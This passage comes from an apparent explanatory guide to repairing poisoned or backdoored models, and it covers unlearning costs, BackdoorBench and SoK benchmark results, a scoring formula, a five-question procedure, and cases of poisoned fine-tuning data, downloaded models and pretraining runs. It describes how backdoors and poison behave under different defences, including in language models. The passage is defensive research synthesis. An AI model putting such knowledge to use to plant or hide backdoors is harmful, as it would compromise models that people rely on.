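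More training on the remaining data can recover some of the lost accuracy. In another test, the researchers used influence-based removal to take 25 deer images out of a CIFAR-10 model, which lowered accuracy to 80.33%. Up to three further passes over the remaining data, sometimes with similar spare images added, raised it to 91.21% at best. Retraining from scratch gave 90.97%.

Those passes use up much of the time saved. The original training made five passes over 70% of the dataset, which would take roughly 1,250 seconds at the speed in the table. The influence step took 520 seconds and three more passes would take about 750, or about 1,270 in total. One pass instead of three would bring the total to about 770 seconds, and the best accuracy after one pass was 90.95%.

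### How settings change the ranking

Larger benchmarks compare more methods, but they mostly leave out retraining. *BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tested 16 defences against 12 backdoor attacks on image classifiers. It covered 11,492 combinations of attack and defence across four kinds of network, four datasets and five shares of poison from 0.1% to 10%. The journal version (Wu and colleagues, August 2025) reports the same number of combinations.

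The best defence depended on how much poison the data contained. Methods that filter out suspicious examples usually let more attacks through as the share of poison rose, probably because they missed more poisoned images. With fine-tuning on clean data, however, attack success first rose with the share of poison, then fell sharply.

Wu and colleagues examined why the amount of poison affects fine-tuning, using an attack that keeps the images' correct labels. With 5% poison, the backdoored model already classified 99% of the clean fine-tuning images correctly, so further training on them changed it little. With 10%, it classified only 92% correctly, and fine-tuning changed it much more.

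Another method, ABL, isolates the images that the network learns fastest and then trains against them. With 10% poison, all 500 images it isolated were poisoned, but with 5%, all 500 were clean. A method that removes a large attack may therefore fail to remove a smaller one.

Adversarial Neuron Pruning and I-BAU worked fairly well at all five poison shares, with a few exceptions. However, the pruning methods were very sensitive to their settings, while changing the setting tested for I-BAU made little difference. Most defences did much worse on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, than on the three datasets with fewer classes or smaller images. Even when a repair stopped the attack there, the model often still gave a wrong label, since there were many more possible wrong labels.

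The benchmark combines the benefit and cost of a repair in one score:

score = (fall in attack success rate − fall in clean accuracy + 1) / 2

Both falls are expressed as fractions, and a rise counts as zero. If a repair lowers attack success from 95% to 5% and accuracy from 93% to 90%, it scores (0.90 − 0.03 + 1) / 2 = 0.935. Doing nothing scores 0.5. A repair that eliminates the same attack but lowers accuracy from 93% to 10% scores 0.56, so it ranks above doing nothing even though the model is useless. An owner should first set a minimum clean accuracy, then compare only the remedies that meet it.

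In *SoK: The Last Line of Defense*, Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) tested defences independently, using the default settings in each method's published code. The table shows four of their results on CIFAR-100, averaged over attacks and network types. NAD is a form of fine-tuning on clean data, and Meta-Sift works on the dataset before training.

| Defence | Attack success, 0.5% poison | Attack success, 20% poison | Clean accuracy, 0.5% poison | Clean accuracy, 20% poison |
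|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering by spectral signatures | 41.4% | 95.3% | 53.6% | 46.5% |
| NAD | 32.0% | 25.0% | 65.1% | 62.1% |
| I-BAU | 24.6% | 26.2% | 39.4% | 38.2% |
| Meta-Sift | 8.3% | 68.3% | 12.6% | 9.1% |

I-BAU looks much worse here than in BackdoorBench. Its models reached only 39.6% accuracy even when the training data contained no poison, so most of the loss did not come from removing a backdoor. A comparison with a never-poisoned twin would reveal this loss.

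On ImageNet, the CIFAR-100 ranking was almost reversed. Meta-Sift kept attack success at or below about 1% with accuracy of roughly 66% to 80%, while I-BAU and NAD left the models with almost no accuracy. An owner who chose by the CIFAR-100 results would have rejected Meta-Sift, the only method that worked on the larger dataset.

Abad and colleagues acknowledge that tuning each method would probably have improved several results. But model owners would also find tuning difficult, because most of the papers give no clear way to choose settings for a new model. Attack success rates also varied widely across ten repeats of one experiment for more than half of the defences, so a single good run is weak evidence that a defence works.

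Comparisons of running time are even scarcer. Of the 183 papers on backdoor defences that Abad and colleagues reviewed, only about 5% reported running times. Three of the methods they tested did not finish within ten hours in some experiments. An owner should time a method on a small part of the task before relying on it for a full repair.

### A procedure for choosing

No ranking fits every case, but five questions rule out most of the options:

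1. Does the owner have the training data? Without it, retraining, sharding and most influence-based methods are impossible. The owner can replace the model, or try a repair that works on the finished network, such as pruning or searching for a trigger and training it away.
2. Does anyone require a guarantee? If a contract or regulator demands exact unlearning, the owner has to retrain from scratch, restart from a clean checkpoint or retrain the affected shards. The guarantee covers only the examples in the forget set.
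3. How complete is the forget set? To estimate this, the owner can plant known poisoned examples in a copy of the dataset and count how many the detector finds. The result applies only to poison of that kind. If many examples may be missing, it is safer to discard the whole suspect source before retraining. Where that isn't possible and the known examples share a trigger, a method such as Potion can weaken the response to the missed ones too.
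4. Which checkpoints did the owner keep? A clean one allows an exact repair and saves most of the training if the poison entered late. Sharding helps only if the owner set it up before the attack.
5. How many repairs does the owner expect? For one repair of a small model, retraining is usually simpler. For frequent repairs of the same model, the owner can use the break-even formula with times measured on that model. For repeated removals from new data, sharding by source may be worth setting up in advance.

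If several remedies remain, the owner can try the one that needs the least computation on a copy of the model and apply the checks described earlier. Gradient ascent should not be the default just because it is quick, since it had failures in the tests by Pawelczyk and colleagues. Before the trial, the owner should decide how much attack success and lost accuracy would count as failure.

### A poisoned fine-tuning set

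Suppose a company fine-tunes an open model with 8 billion parameters on 10,000 examples, then finds 60 poisoned examples among the 2,000 that came from one contractor. The company still has the base model and all the data, and by the earlier estimate, the computing for another fine-tuning run would cost about $1.

The company should remove all 2,000 examples and fine-tune the base model again. This also removes any poison the detector missed in the contractor's data, and no approximate method could save enough computing time to justify the risk. If the new model lacks a skill that only the contractor's examples taught, staff can check some of those examples by hand, add them back and fine-tune again.

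If the company has lost the data but knows the trigger or has a few poisoned examples, it could instead try weight editing or early-stopped gradient ascent and compare the result with the original base model. With or without the data, it should also test the base model for the same behaviour.

### A downloaded model

For someone who downloaded a finished model, the simplest remedy is often to replace it with one from a trusted source. If the publisher names the base model, the user can also fine-tune that base on their own data.

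An owner who only suspects a problem needs to test the model first. For summarizers poisoned without a trigger, Thota and Nilizadeh slightly alter the opening sentences of documents, for instance by misspelling or rephrasing them. They then measure how much more often the model leaves those sentences out:

sensitivity = (omission rate after alteration − ordinary omission rate) / ordinary omission rate

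If a model normally omits 5% of opening sentences but omits 20% after alteration, its sensitivity is 3. Clean models averaged 3, with a standard deviation of 1.5. Average scores for poisoned models ranged from 8.2 to 10.9, and a threshold of 7.5 separated the two groups completely. However, the written rule sets the threshold two standard deviations above the clean average, which gives 6.0. An owner testing another kind of summarizer should use clean models of that kind to set the threshold.

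This test detects poisoning but doesn't repair the model. If the owner has to keep the model, the choice of repair depends on what else they know or have. NEEDLE needs the trigger, BEEAR needs examples of the harmful behaviour, and OrthoPurify, a method for vision-language models, needs the published pretrained weights. If the model is an image classifier and the owner has a small clean dataset, I-BAU or Adversarial Neuron Pruning may work.

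None of these methods is guaranteed to work, and a general bias without a trigger is especially hard to remove. For language models, *BackdoorLLM* (Li et al., 2025) provides a toolkit with seven defences that an owner could try on copies of the model. The toolkit deals with backdoors, so good results would not rule out other kinds of poisoning.

### A poisoned pretraining run

When a developer finds poison in its pretraining data, the choice of remedy depends most on when the first poisoned document appeared in training. If all the poison came from a dataset added late in the run, the developer can return to the last checkpoint before that dataset was added and repeat the training from there.

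If the poisoned documents are scattered throughout the corpus, an exact repair means repeating nearly the entire training run. By the earlier estimates, that would cost about $35,000 for a 13-billion-parameter research model and $870 million for a frontier model. A research group might pay the smaller sum, particularly if it needs a clean model for later experiments.

The owner of the larger model has good reason to try approximate remedies first, since even a small chance of success could justify the computation they require. But the evidence for these methods comes mainly from small classifiers and fine-tuned models. The owner would also have to narrow the search for poisoned data by source, date or a known phrase before computing influence scores.

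If the approximate repair fails, the developer has to withdraw the model, restrict its use or pretrain again. If it appears to succeed, the developer can keep testing the model while it is in use, remove the poisoned documents from the corpus, and leave the exact repair to the next planned pretraining run. During that run, the developer should save checkpoints regularly and record when each document enters training. It should also add the least trusted sources last if this doesn't harm performance.
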